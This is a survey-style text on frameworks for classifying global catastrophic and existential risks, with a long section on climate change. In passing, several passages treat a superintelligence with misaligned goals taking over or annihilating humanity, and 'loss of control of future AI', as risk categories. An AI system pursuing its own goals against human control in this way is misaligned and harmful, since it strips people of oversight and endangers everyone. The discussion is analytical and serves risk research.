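Dator's collapse can have any cause. William Halal and Michael Marien proposed the word "megacrisis" for several global threats, including climate change, energy shortages and financial instability, that converge into one crisis. In *Facing the Global Megacrisis* (2011), they asked experts and others how severe such a crisis would be and how likely each of four outcomes was.

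Many futurists build four scenarios from a grid with two axes. In *Four Future Scenarios for the Global System*, Halal and Marien preferred a single axis from pessimism to optimism, to ask whether the world as a whole would get better or worse.

In Decline to Disaster, the worst scenario, governments cannot agree on anything, huge releases of methane speed up warming, the economy sinks into depression, and civilisation collapses in many parts of the world. In Muddling Down, half-measures lead to a kind of "high-tech dark age" in which more states fail and life gets worse for most people. In Muddling Up, governments and companies act slowly, but growing knowledge and a sense of urgency help them avert widespread disaster. In Rise to Maturity, the world moves quickly and smoothly to a new global order and largely avoids energy shortages, climate change and global conflict.

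The respondents gave a combined probability of 60 per cent to Decline to Disaster and Muddling Down, and 40 per cent to the two better outcomes. This is a gloomy result, but it is hard to know what it measures. The respondents were a mixture of experts and other people, so they represent neither an expert panel nor the general public. The boundary between muddling down and muddling up is also largely subjective. Parts of Muddling Down resemble the news of 2011, with a slow recovery from the Great Recession and the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, blocking reform in the United States. Anyone who chose it may therefore have been describing the present as much as forecasting. Dator had noticed in his workshops that people usually begin by assuming that whatever is happening now will continue.

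None of the four scenarios ends in human extinction. Even Decline to Disaster leaves some parts of the world functioning, so it would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense only if the rest never recovered. Climate change is one of the main forces in the story, while pandemics and cyberattacks "may add to the decline". Artificial intelligence, which the two futurists did not treat as a threat in 2011, appears only in Muddling Up, where it helps people to understand their problems.

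The joint article on the survey ends with two analyses of the result, one guardedly optimistic and the other decidedly pessimistic. Halal, who ran a technology forecasting service, was the optimist. In *Through the megacrisis*, Halal (2013) accepts that respondents expect major disasters, but he also draws on expert estimates of when green business, alternative energy, artificial intelligence and other advances would enter mainstream use. He concludes that these advances are likely to carry the world to a more sophisticated level of development by about 2020. Several of the technologies have spread widely since, but there is less evidence of a more mature global order. Even accurate technology forecasts would not have resolved the disagreement, because the pessimistic scenarios were mostly about governments failing to act.

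Twelve other futurists replied in the December 2011 issue of the *Journal of Futures Studies*. Ronald Havelock titled his reply "Apocalyptic Fears Have no Basis in Fact". Kelleher argued in *Towards a Planetary Conversation?* that separate trend lines are a poor way to define a megacrisis if it arises from a non-linear system, where small causes can have large effects and problems feed one another. She recommended mapping the connections instead.

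The organisers had hoped Markley would estimate severity, probability and timing, but he declined. Instead, he drew up his own template and made five suggestions about method, all aimed at recovering well from whatever level of disruption occurs. This was reasonable, since a community can store seed and train nurses without agreeing whether the chance of disaster is 30 or 60 per cent. But governments have limited money, and they need a rough idea of how bad things may get to decide whether to prepare for a hard winter or for the loss of the power grid.

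### Chains of events that end in extinction

The 2009 issue of *Futures* had already extended the idea of combined threats to human extinction. Any one hazard would probably spare some people in mines, on remote islands or on submarines, so an extinction scenario needs several events in a row. Tonn and MacGregor called their scenario "A singular chain of events". *Human extinction scenario frameworks* (Lopes et al., 2009) provided the issue's framework for writing such scenarios. Its stated purpose was to learn how to change before catastrophe strikes.

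A hypothetical example shows why the links between events matter. Suppose a nuclear war leads to years of failed harvests, the hunger leads to epidemics, and the scattered survivors dwindle until they are too few to sustain a population. If each of these four steps has a one in ten chance and the steps are independent, the chance of the whole chain is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. If instead each disaster leaves people less able to cope with the next, so that the chance of every step after the first rises to one in two, the chance of the whole chain is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 80. Extinction becomes 125 times more likely even though the chance of war stays the same.

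A writer can make any chain look almost impossible by dividing it into enough steps, and thousands of chains that nobody has written down may add to the total probability. But a vivid story makes each step feel natural, and readers tend to forget to multiply the probabilities, so the chain seems more likely than it is. Extinction scenarios are therefore probably more useful for finding weak links than for estimating probability. In the invented case, a country with good food stores might stop the chain at the second step, whatever started it.

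### Polycrisis and the stress-trigger-crisis model

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, has since produced something like the map that Kelleher wanted. Its researchers study polycrisis, in which crises in several global systems become causally entangled and together do more harm than they would separately. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) covers the causal mechanisms, and *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* (Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon, 2024) defines the vocabulary for governments, firms and communities.

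The fullest account of what lies behind such crises is *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025), a report for the financial industry. It separates three things that lists of global risks often mix up:

- A stress is a slow process, lasting years or decades, that makes a system less able to recover from shocks.
- A trigger is a fast event, lasting seconds to weeks, whose time and place are largely unpredictable.
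- A crisis is what follows when triggers and stresses together push the system out of its normal range into a volatile and harmful state.

In a forest, several seasons of drought are the stress, a lightning strike is the trigger, and the fire is the crisis. During Canada's record wildfire season of 2023, several political leaders blamed lightning and unattended campfires. Lawrence and colleagues call this "trigger fixation", and they think it lets leaders avoid responsibility for the drought, the warming and the poor forest management that made the fires so destructive.

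Polycrisis researchers divide stresses into pressures, which build up like the strain before an earthquake; contradictions, in which a system undermines itself; and vulnerabilities, which a system acquires as it grows more complex. Before 2007, the world's banks were vulnerable in this way because they were densely connected and held similar products, so trouble in the American mortgage market nearly brought down the global banking system. *Understanding polycrisis* (2025) adds that the financial stress combined with limits on the oil supply and long-standing problems in food production, so the banking crisis affected food prices.

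Lawrence and colleagues list 14 stresses that act on nine global systems, such as health, energy and world order. Each stress usually starts in one system and weakens several others. Climate heating, for instance, also affects food, health and infrastructure. In this model, crises can strike together without one having caused the other, because the same stress may have weakened both systems. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Shocks and polycrises* (2025) offers some statistical support for this pattern, reporting that shocks linked to climate, technology and conflict are far more likely than others to coincide. But coincidence alone cannot show whether one shock caused another, whether they had a common cause, or whether poor countries simply suffer more shocks of every kind.

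Megacrisis and polycrisis are similar concepts, and many people would use either word for the same set of crises. Halal and Marien list threats and ask what the outcome will be, while the Cascade researchers say much less about outcomes and more about how problems spread from one system to another. The Cascade model is more useful for deciding what to repair, but less useful for estimating how likely a disaster is, because its list of stresses doesn't include probabilities. Some critics reject the assumption that crises make one another worse. They point out that a crisis often leads to invention and cooperation, and that a response to one problem can relieve others, as home insulation reduces both fuel bills and emissions.

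The model also leaves out whether the damage is permanent, which matters for existential risk. A crisis in the model ends when the system settles into either its old state or a new one, and the new state may be worse. After a collapse without recovery, the crisis would be over once the survivors had settled into subsistence farming, which is when Bostrom's catastrophe becomes permanent.

### Sudden events and slow convergence

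The Cascade model of stress, trigger and crisis suggests that disasters are often both sudden and slow. A bridge may collapse in an afternoon after rusting for thirty years, and explaining the collapse requires both facts. Many of Petersen's wild cards would be triggers in this model, and much of Halal and Marien's megacrisis would be stress. On this view, the two terms often describe the same disaster, with "wild card" referring to the sudden event and "megacrisis" to the long build-up before it.

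Lawrence and colleagues go too far when they write that trigger events only become triggers because stresses have already eroded a system's resilience. A large enough asteroid would destroy even a resilient world, and a population could shrink slowly for centuries without any identifiable trigger. They also say that while stresses keep getting worse, some trigger will "almost inevitably" come along. This could make their theory impossible to disprove, since any crisis would count as proof of the stress and any quiet year would only mean that the trigger had not come yet. They partly guard against this by requiring that a stress demonstrably weaken recovery, which researchers can check by measuring whether the damage from each successive shock takes longer and costs more to repair.

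Bostrom's definition covers all these cases because it does not depend on speed, so a sudden event and a slow convergence can be the same kind of risk. An asteroid and a centuries-long decline are both existential catastrophes if they end in extinction. Writers on artificial intelligence can share the definition even if they disagree about whether the danger is one decisive takeover or an accumulation of smaller harms.

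Sudden events and slow convergences of crises require different responses. Early detection, stockpiles and rehearsed plans are useful against a sudden event. A slow convergence leaves more time to act, but governments face no fixed deadline, and those who benefit from the present arrangement can keep asking for more time.

The slow processes can also determine how much damage a sudden event does. A volcanic eruption that ruined two harvests would be terrible but endurable in a world with full granaries and working trade. If it came during a war, after decades of soil depletion, the survivors might never rebuild, which would make it an existential catastrophe. An estimate of the danger based only on the volcano will therefore miss part of the risk.

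## Ways of grouping the risks

Risks can be grouped by cause, by outcome or by how they kill people, and the same risk can fall into a different group each time. A volcanic eruption that ruins two harvests is a natural disaster, like an asteroid strike. Its outcome puts it in the same group as any war or plague whose survivors never rebuild. The way it kills is most similar to nuclear war, because both can fill the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight until crops fail. All three groupings are correct, but they would lead a government to spend its money on different things.

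Sundaram and Mani (2025) reviewed the main ways of classifying these risks in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, written for the United Nations' disaster office. They distinguish schemes that classify end states, which mostly come from philosophers, from schemes that classify causes and processes. They think we can learn more about what to prevent from the second kind. Other schemes sort risks by how much attention they attract or by who is responsible for dealing with them.

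### Natural or human-made, accident or attack

The simplest grouping is by cause, natural or human-made. Bostrom concluded in 2002 that the greatest existential risks over the next couple of centuries come from the activities of advanced civilisations. He reasoned that natural forces have not wiped out our species in hundreds of thousands of years, so they probably won't in the next two hundred, whereas nobody has any experience of the technologies we are now developing. This is a good argument, but another point in the same paper weakens it. Only survivors can look back at their record, so ours would show no extinction even if most planets like the Earth lose their life early.

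Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar division in 2025, which Sundaram and Mani summarise. He thinks that volcanoes, asteroids and space weather have little potential to be existential. He is less certain about the risks that human activity produces, including climate change, biological agents, nuclear war and artificial intelligence, and he thinks they warrant work on prevention. A disease that jumps from an animal to a person also fits this second group, because human activity helps it spread. Bostrom names travel, food trade and city life as reasons why a new disease can now reach so many people. Disaster researchers go further and often say that "there is no such thing as a natural disaster", as Nathaniel Cooke explains in an introduction to their field. An earthquake is natural, for example, but the harm it does depends partly on how well people have built their houses.

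Human-made risks can be divided further into accidents and attacks. Bostrom lists the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, by which he means self-copying machines the size of bacteria, separately from its accidental misuse. He worries less about accidental misuse, because engineers could, for example, make the machines depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild. But he admits that the two categories can overlap. A country keeps nuclear missiles on alert deliberately, but a war that starts with a false alarm is still an accident. Climate change doesn't fit either category. People don't burn coal in order to cause flooding in places like Bangladesh, but the flooding is hard to call an accident after decades of warnings.

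Grouping risks by cause helps to decide who should act, such as intelligence services to look for attackers or safety inspectors to look for leaking laboratories. The cause matters less once a disaster has begun. In a pandemic, for example, patients need the same beds and oxygen wherever the virus came from. A widely accepted definition of global catastrophic biological risks, which Sundaram and Mani quote, accordingly covers natural outbreaks, deliberate releases and laboratory escapes together.

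### Bostrom's four endings

Bostrom's own classification sets causes aside and sorts existential risks by how the human story ends:

- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, through either an accident or an attack.
- In a crunch, human life continues, but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into something posthuman.
- In a shriek, a posthuman world arrives, but it is only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
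- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything we value.

Most of the familiar dangers are bangs. Bostrom's eleven entries in that class include nuclear war, asteroids and the chance that we live in a computer simulation that somebody turns off. One of the crunches is a world government that stops progress for good. In one of the shrieks, a human mind copied into a computer makes itself more and more intelligent, then prevents anybody else from doing the same. The whimpers are more remote. In one, evolution among posthumans slowly wears away their values. In another, hostile aliens conquer a civilisation so large that the conquest takes ages. Every class also has an entry for something unforeseen.

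Bostrom classes both natural and engineered pandemics as bangs. Runaway warming, in which the heating feeds itself as it may have on Venus, is also a bang, though he lists it last. He calls moderate warming endurable, so it falls outside the scheme. A badly programmed superintelligence is a bang if it annihilates humanity, and a shriek if it takes over and shapes the posthuman world to its faulty goals. Cyberterrorism is in none of the four classes.

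These classes describe endings better than hazards, since one hazard can lead to several endings. Bostrom lists nuclear war as a bang, for example, but he also says some people might survive it and fail to rebuild civilisation, which would be a crunch. The scheme is useful for deciding what kind of preparation could matter. A refuge might save a few people from a bang, and a library might help survivors avoid a crunch, but neither would do much against a permanent world tyranny. The scheme is less useful for deciding whom to fund, because an engineered virus and a superintelligence with the wrong goals are both bangs, and someone who understands one may know nothing about the other.

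In 2013 Bostrom restated the scheme around technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) lists the four resulting classes: humanity dies out before reaching maturity, never reaches it, reaches it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it but falls into ruin before making full use of it. The last three depend on the disputed idea of humanity's potential.

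### Torres's three Great Challenges

A third approach is to look for forces that drive many disasters at once. In *Facing disaster*, Torres (2018) identifies three for this century, called the Great Challenges. One is environmental degradation, including climate change and global biodiversity loss. Another is the spread of unprecedented destructive power across society through dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. The last is algorithms that exceed human intelligence in every cognitive domain but do not share our values. Torres argues that each is sufficient to cause a significant loss of expected value in the future, so solving only two would not be enough.

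The second challenge is the most original part of the scheme because it treats many different weapons as one problem. A machine that assembles DNA can help to make a vaccine or a deadly pathogen. Bostrom's engineered virus and malicious nanobots both belong here, as would a cyberweapon that a small group could use to disable power grids on several continents. In all these cases, a growing number of people can do great harm, whatever tool they choose. That suggests controls on access, such as checks on who orders DNA or limits on who may publish instructions for making a dangerous virus.

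It also separates two dangers from AI that people often discuss as one. A program that helps a terrorist design a pathogen belongs under the second challenge, because the human supplies the bad intention. A superintelligence that pursues its own goals belongs under the third. Keeping malicious people from using the AI could prevent the terrorist's misuse but would do little about the superintelligence.

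But the three headings do not cover every risk. A flu virus that evolves on a poultry farm involves neither a dual-use technology nor an algorithm, and it counts as environmental degradation only if one stretches the term to include farming. Asteroids and volcanoes do not fit either. A war between governments that have had nuclear weapons for seventy years is also an awkward case, because the destructive power stays with the governments that already held it. The scheme works better as an argument about priorities than as a way to classify risks.

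### What fails, how it spreads and why nobody stops it

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks each scenario into three parts: which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people do not prevent or limit it. A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. In the paper's example, an asteroid hits because we lack the technology to deflect it (the failure of prevention), dust travels around the globe (the spread), and the lack of sunlight undermines the food system (the critical system).

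Avin and colleagues sort critical systems into seven groups, ranging from physical and chemical processes, through cells, organs and whole organisms, to ecosystems and the technology that societies rely on. They distinguish three kinds of spread: natural processes on a global scale, such as winds and ocean currents; human networks, such as air travel; and replicators, which are things that get copied, such as viruses, computer worms and ideologies. Failures of prevention occur at four levels, from the individual to arrangements beyond any one institution. One of their examples is the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, where the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it.

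Even at this coarse level, there are 7 × 3 × 4 = 84 combinations. Avin and colleagues hope that going through them will reveal disasters nobody has thought about, though they concede that this can't guarantee against black swans. Their table covers only eight scenarios, and only systems and spread. They leave out failures of prevention because including them would split every scenario into many. For example, a pandemic that starts because a country spent too little on monitoring its livestock is a different policy problem from one that starts with a laboratory leak, even if the virus is the same.

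The eight scenarios include natural and engineered pandemics and weaponised AI. Climate change is not one of them, but two related risks are included, ecosystem collapse and the sudden warming that could follow if a programme to cool the planet stopped. Cyberattacks have no scenario of their own but appear as an example of how harm spreads, because an attack can move at the speed of digital communication, shut down health and security systems, and disrupt mines and power plants.

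The table is useful mainly for finding a defence that works against several hazards. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear wars are unrelated, but they can all darken the sky and cause mass starvation. The sunless food that Denkenberger and Pearce studied would therefore help against all three. Avin and colleagues warn that a measure isn't necessarily better because it covers more hazards, since cost, effectiveness and probability also matter. A cheap vaccine against one likely disease might well save more people than an expensive food factory that protects against three unlikely disasters.

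Bruce Tonn and a colleague, Stiefel, developed a related framework in 2013, which Sundaram and Mani describe. It divides extinction into stages. First, an event such as the destruction of the world's oil supply causes food and health systems to collapse, and people die of hunger and uncontrolled disease. Then civilisation and its technology collapse, and the remaining people live in separate enclaves. In the last stage, they cannot adapt, and natural disasters kill them. Society could still intervene between the stages.

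### Sexy and unsexy risks

Kuhlemann (2019), in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, sorts catastrophic risks by whether they attract interest. She argues that many of the risks people call existential are "sexy", while others just as worthy of attention are "unsexy". In Cooke's summary, a sexy risk fits clearly within one or a few academic disciplines, arrives within hours or at most a few years, and involves a flattering view of human technology as its cause, its cure or both. Examples include a hostile takeover by AI and a pandemic. An unsexy risk crosses disciplines, builds up slowly as people's sense of what is normal shifts, and comes mainly from everyday behaviour. Climate change is one, but Kuhlemann's best example is overpopulation.

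In a 2018 conference talk, *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, she added that sexy risks get more money and airtime, while people play down unsexy ones or describe them as something else. The scheme may help a funder check a research programme for gaps, since a programme that covers only sexy risks has probably missed something.

The scheme classifies how a hazard is described as much as the hazard itself. A pandemic that kills within months fits the sexy class, but researchers in Cambridge have also considered whether chronic diseases that spread between people, which could take decades to do their damage, could become a global catastrophe. AI would also fit the sexy class less well if it gradually took over office jobs. Kuhlemann says unsexy risks may be far more urgent than some or all sexy ones, but that needs evidence about the harm they would do, which a typology can't supply. Overpopulation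 is a difficult example for her, because the United Nations now expects the world's population to peak before the end of this century. Climate change is a difficult example too, because it is well known. Even within existential risk studies, Jehn and colleagues found a distinct cluster of papers about it.

### The Millennium Project's two lists

Futurists who advise governments often group problems into areas of work for a policy agenda. The Millennium Project maintains a list of 15 Global Challenges: sustainable development and climate change; clean water; population and resources; democratisation; global foresight and decision-making; the global convergence of information technology; the gap between rich and poor; health; education and learning; peace and conflict; the status of women; transnational organised crime; energy; science and technology; and global ethics. Some of these are not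 dangers, and the list is broad enough to include work done by almost any government department.

The project keeps threats of extinction separate. The Millennium Project's *Proposed UN Office of Strategic Threats* (2021), an early version of the proposal behind the open letter, says that shrinking supplies of fresh water, concentrated wealth and ethnic violence do not threaten our species with extinction. Then it lists ten things that do:

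- a single person with a weapon of mass destruction, most likely from synthetic biology
- loss of control of future AI
- nuclear escalation and proliferation
- uncontrollable pandemics
- catastrophic global warming
- an asteroid collision
- a weakening of the Earth's magnetic shield
- a "solar gamma ray burst"
- malicious nanotechnology
- an accident at a particle accelerator

The list is mistaken about gamma-ray bursts, which come from dying or colliding stars and cannot come from our Sun. Bostrom had left both solar flares and gamma-ray bursts off his list because he considered them too unlikely to end humanity.

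Climate change is on both lists, but only "catastrophic" warming counts as a threat to survival. The project therefore sorts partly by severity, as Bostrom does when he separates runaway from moderate warming. Keeping two lists lets people repair water systems without first working out how humanity might go extinct. But the separation can mislead, because a problem on the first list could lead to a disaster on the second. A water shortage will not kill everyone, for example, but it might contribute to a war between two nuclear powers.

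### Where the four hazards fall

The table places the four hazards in each scheme. An asterisk marks a placement that follows from the scheme's logic but is not explicit in the source.

| Scheme | Climate change | Pandemics | Cyberterrorism | Artificial superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Human-made, a side effect | Natural, accidental or deliberate | Human-made, deliberate | Human-made, accidental or deliberate |
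| Bostrom's endings | Bang if runaway; otherwise endurable | Bang | Not listed | Bang or shriek |
| Great Challenges | Environmental degradation | Dual-use technology if engineered;* no clear place if natural* | Dual-use technology* | Misaligned algorithms |
| Avin and colleagues | Food and ecosystems, through air and water* | The human body, through replicators and travel | Power, health and security systems, through digital networks | Listed only as weaponised AI; digital networks* |
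| Kuhlemann | Unsexy | Sexy | Sexy* | Sexy |
| 15 Global Challenges | Sustainable development and climate change | Health* | Information technology or organised crime* | Information technology or science and technology* |
| Millennium Project's threats | Listed if catastrophic | Listed | Not listed | Listed |

Several schemes group engineered pandemics with superintelligence. Both can be "bangs", both are classed as "sexy" risks, and both are on the Millennium Project's list of threats. Torres separates them, as do Avin and colleagues, and these schemes more closely reflect the action each risk requires. For example, stockpiling masks for a pandemic would not help against a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

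Cyberterrorism and engineered pandemics are a less obvious pair. Both give a few people great destructive power, and both can use something that copies itself and spreads through a network. Some of the same responses may therefore apply to both, such as watching for the first cases and cutting connections before they spread. Their outcomes differ sharply because a computer worm can't infect people, which probably explains why cyberterrorism is missing from the two lists that include only risks of extinction or something like it.

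Climate change is the only one of the four risks that is clearly "unsexy", and Torres puts it under a heading that none of the others share, except perhaps natural disease. It belongs with superintelligence and pandemics only when the risks are grouped by how bad their worst case could be. Natural pandemics are the hardest to place, and the word "pandemic" covers such different causes that pandemics could reasonably be split into two categories.

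### What lists of hazards leave out

Critics say that all such lists name what strikes us but leave out why it does so much damage. Disaster researchers divide risk further, into hazard, exposure, vulnerability, capacity and response. In Cooke's example of a village, an earthquake is the hazard, the village's location in an earthquake zone is its exposure, and its poorly built houses are its vulnerability. Its capacity is the villagers' skill and equipment, and its response is the relief operation they organise. A common short version is risk = hazard × vulnerability. Sundaram and Mani report that Liu and others extended this idea in 2018, arguing that either an existential hazard or an existential vulnerability could make a risk existential.

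A list that names only hazards leaves out how well the world could withstand them. Suppose a huge volcanic eruption has a 1 in 100 chance of happening this century and, if it happens, a 1 in 5 chance of ending civilisation. The risk is 1/100 × 1/5, or 1 in 500. If the world then builds up food reserves that reduce the second figure to 1 in 20, the risk falls to 1 in 2,000, even though the eruption is just as likely. Cooke warns against using such formulas for real calculations, because the components overlap, but they do show that there is more than one way to reduce a risk.

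Cremer and Kemp make this criticism most strongly. They think researchers should ask how much climate change adds to the overall chance of extinction, given the world's weaknesses, and that it is naive to ask whether climate change is an existential risk. They also object to Toby Ord's distinction between direct risks and "risk factors", which make other disasters more likely. In their view, we do not understand society well enough to draw that line. They write that a field searching for one hazard that could kill everybody "will end up writing science fiction", because the search favours speculative dangers such as AI, where nobody can yet rule out the scenarios.

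In one of Cooke's scenarios, worsening climate change, inequality and AI-written misinformation drive a group of eco-terrorists to steal what they need to make several deadly viruses. They release the viruses at airports, and dysfunctional governments respond too late to save anyone. Cooke asks whether that was "extinction from synthetic biology". It would have to go under that heading in a list of risks, although a less divided society might have prevented the attack and better governments might have contained the viruses.

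The criticism is right about prediction, but lists are still useful because governments manage these dangers largely hazard by hazard. The World Health Organization deals with disease, for example, and a separate treaty bans biological weapons. Ministers can therefore use a list of hazards to find out whom to contact, which they usually can't do with a diagram of global vulnerability. But Kemp and Rhodes, whose 2020 survey of international governance Sundaram and Mani cite, found that even the laws on particular hazards are usually inadequate, and responsibility for shared vulnerabilities is much less clear. If each agency deals only with its own hazard, nobody may be maintaining the food reserves that would help against several hazards.

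Superintelligence is the hardest case for the critics, because a machine that could defeat any defence would make every society vulnerable, however well organised. Cooke answers that even if everyone would be exposed to a hostile superintelligence, nobody is exposed before it exists, so researchers should ask which decisions would create it and at what points people could still stop. Governments can then act on those decisions, such as a company's plan to train a new model, before anyone has to work out how to survive the result.

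## Climate change

Climate change is the slowest of the four hazards, and governments have known about it for decades. This makes it hard to describe as a wild card, since futurists' wild cards are supposed to surprise people. It is also hard to assess under Bostrom's definition, which depends on a final outcome that may come many steps and more than a century after the emissions. Nearly everyone in both fields agrees that warming will do great harm. They disagree about whether it could permanently end civilisation, and whether the cause would be the heat itself or the famines, wars and failed governments that might follow.

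### A wild card that everyone can see

Hines traces climate change through three of Markley's types. It began as Type I, possible but unlikely. It became Type II when scientists thought it very likely but most of the public had not noticed, and Type III once the public began to argue about it. The sequence is Hines's own, but Hines notes that Markley had used global warming as an example of Type II, when experts are persuaded and everyone else is unaware or unconvinced.

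The American record fits this fairly well. The American Institute of Physics dates full public awareness to the hot summer of 1988, when a few outspoken scientists warned that rapid change might be near. Corporations and conservatives then spent large sums on spreading doubt, and American media did not report clearly that scientists had settled the matter until about 2005. Type IV, in which everyone expects the event, should have come next, but most Americans came to feel vaguely that somebody should act, while doubt grew on the political right. Climate change therefore remained Type III for the country as a whole, although it was Type IV for many Americans.

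Markley also listed reasons why people disbelieve a probable event, and Hines reproduces the list: ignorance, ignoring what one knows, a clash with cherished beliefs, disinformation, taboo, censorship and the poor reputation of whoever gives the warning. Ignorance probably explains most of the disbelief in climate change before 1988, and disinformation and cherished beliefs much of what came later. A public lecture can inform people who don't know about warming, but it may only annoy those whose politics depend on warming being false.

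Futurists disagree about whether climate change is too slow to be a wild card. Bengston notes that some writers allow wild cards to unfold over long periods. He places Type II events "in plain sight", along with what the policy analyst Michele Wucker calls gray rhinos, which are large and likely dangers that people ignore. Petersen, who required wild cards to happen quickly, wrote in *Wild Cards* that the environmental crisis could easily produce a variety of them, although most people saw it as gradual. His framing seems the most useful, because people expect the warming but could still be surprised by an abrupt event that it causes, such as harvest failures on three continents in one summer. *Appendix 2*, a list of wild cards published by Cambridge University Press, treats global cooling as the surprise instead.

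### Extreme warming and tipping points

Climate change could lead directly to catastrophe by making some places too hot or dry to live in and putting others under the sea, leaving too little land to support everyone. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects warming this century of 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries carry out all their pledges. In each case, there is about a one in three chance that warming will be greater than projected.

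Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021), in *Re-framing the threat of global warming*, cite a much higher figure, 8°C or more by 2100, for what they call runaway warming, in which the climate's own feedbacks add to the heat. The figure comes from a simulation of low clouds over the oceans, which cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The clouds broke up once carbon dioxide passed about 1,200 parts per million, nearly three times today's level. Current policies do not lead there by 2100, so the figure illustrates what feedbacks could do but is a poor forecast. It is also far milder than the runaway heating on Venus that Bostrom had in mind. Few climate scientists think people could cause heating that extreme by burning fossil fuels.

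A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system shifts to a new state and does not easily shift back. As an ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. The Great Transition Initiative, an online forum on global futures, summarises an older assessment by the US National Research Council of fourteen extreme impacts that might occur abruptly this century. The council found a strong probability of two: mass extinctions of species, and extreme droughts, floods and storms. It considered a collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet plausible but could not give a probability. The collapse would raise sea level by three to four metres.

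None of these changes would kill everyone. A sea-level rise of four metres would flood many of the world's major ports, but probably over centuries, and people can move inland. Even a world 8°C hotter would probably have some cool land near the poles. Climate change would therefore cause extinction directly only under assumptions that few people defend. Greaves mentions a milder case that is easier to imagine, a permanent cut in the number of people the Earth can support.

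### From a failed harvest to a failed state

The indirect risk comes from how people react to warming. Warming reduces harvests, hunger leads to unrest or war, and a weakened government copes badly with the next shock. Richards and colleagues name about ten historical cases that resemble this, including the Classic Maya in the eighth to tenth centuries and the Akkadian Empire in Mesopotamia about 4,200 years ago. Drought contributed to both collapses. But those societies were fairly isolated, the climate changes were natural, and scholars dispute how much other causes mattered. Nobody has yet worked out statistically how often climate was the main cause. A list of collapses also leaves out the societies that survived similar droughts.

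Richards and colleagues therefore looked for modern evidence. They reviewed about 3,000 publications and kept 41 that used data from 1990 or later to study how climate change affects food and, through food, starvation (nine studies), deaths in conflict (20) or emigration (12). These outcomes stand in for collapse because each removes people from a society. The team drew a diagram of causes and effects for each study, with about 1,150 links in total, and merged these into a single causal loop diagram with 39 variables and 105 links. A plus sign on a link means that the two variables move in the same direction, and a minus sign that they move in opposite directions.

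One chain in the diagram can connect a drought in one country to fighting in another. Suppose that drought ruins the wheat crop of a large exporter, so less wheat reaches the world market and the international price rises. The chain then continues in a poor country that imports most of its bread:

1. The national price of food rises with the international price (plus).
2. As the price rises, fewer families can afford enough food (minus).
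3. As access to food falls, food insecurity rises (minus).
4. As food insecurity rises, so does conflict (plus).

The two minus signs cancel, so a higher world price leads to more conflict. The chain can also form a loop, because fighting keeps farmers out of their fields, which makes food scarcer and leads to more fighting. People who flee need food and services in the country they reach, which can cause tension there. The economic shock also weakens the government, which might otherwise have broken the chain at the second step by subsidising bread. The diagram contains about 32,000 feedback loops.

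The diagram has limits, most of which Richards and colleagues acknowledge. A thick line means that many studies have examined a link, not necessarily that the link is strong. Where studies disagreed about a relationship, the team kept the version with the most support, which hides exceptions. The diagram also leaves out time delays and quantities, so nobody can use it to work out how much hunger it takes to start a war. Researchers know roughly how little food a person can survive on, but they know of no similar threshold for conflict or migration. The most serious limit is that the last step, from starvation, conflict or emigration to the collapse of a modern society, is an inference. The team found no study that made this link, because no modern society has collapsed in the way the Maya did.

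Some evidence also counts against the causal chain. Farmers have raised the yields of the main crops for decades while the planet warmed, and gains from better seeds and irrigation may exceed the losses from further warming in most years. A bad year that hits several large exporters at once is probably a greater danger than a fall in average yields, especially if those countries respond by banning exports.

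Climate change can also add to existential risk by making other disasters more likely and harder to recover from. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a major nuclear war this century is 10 per cent, and that the survivors have a 5 per cent chance of never rebuilding. The risk of permanent collapse is then 0.10 × 0.05, or 1 in 200. If heat and food shortages raise the first figure to 12 per cent and the second to 8 per cent, the risk becomes 0.12 × 0.08, or nearly 1 in 100. In this example, climate change would almost double an existential risk that most lists would count under nuclear war.

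### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), the Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp and ten co-authors argued that scientists should study catastrophic climate change far more. They gave four reasons for concern. Climate change played a part in past collapses and mass extinctions. It could trigger other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. It could strain many systems until they fail together, and it could leave humanity unable to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. They proposed research on each kind of harm and an "integrated catastrophe assessment" to combine the results. As an example of the potential harm, they noted that about 30 million people then lived in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. In a scenario with high emissions and rapid population growth, about two billion people would do so by 2070, some of them in countries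 with nuclear weapons.

They argued from ordinary risk management that a small chance of losing civilisation should get at least as much attention as the risk of a house fire, which people insure against although most houses never burn. They also cited an analysis which found that reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, gave little coverage to warming above 3°C compared with how likely it was.

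Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that the paper relied on emissions scenarios that were no longer plausible. They thought scientists had, if anything, studied extreme scenarios too much. They also warned that exaggerated fears do harm, citing the overpopulation scare of the 1960s and 1970s, which encouraged some governments to sterilise people by force.

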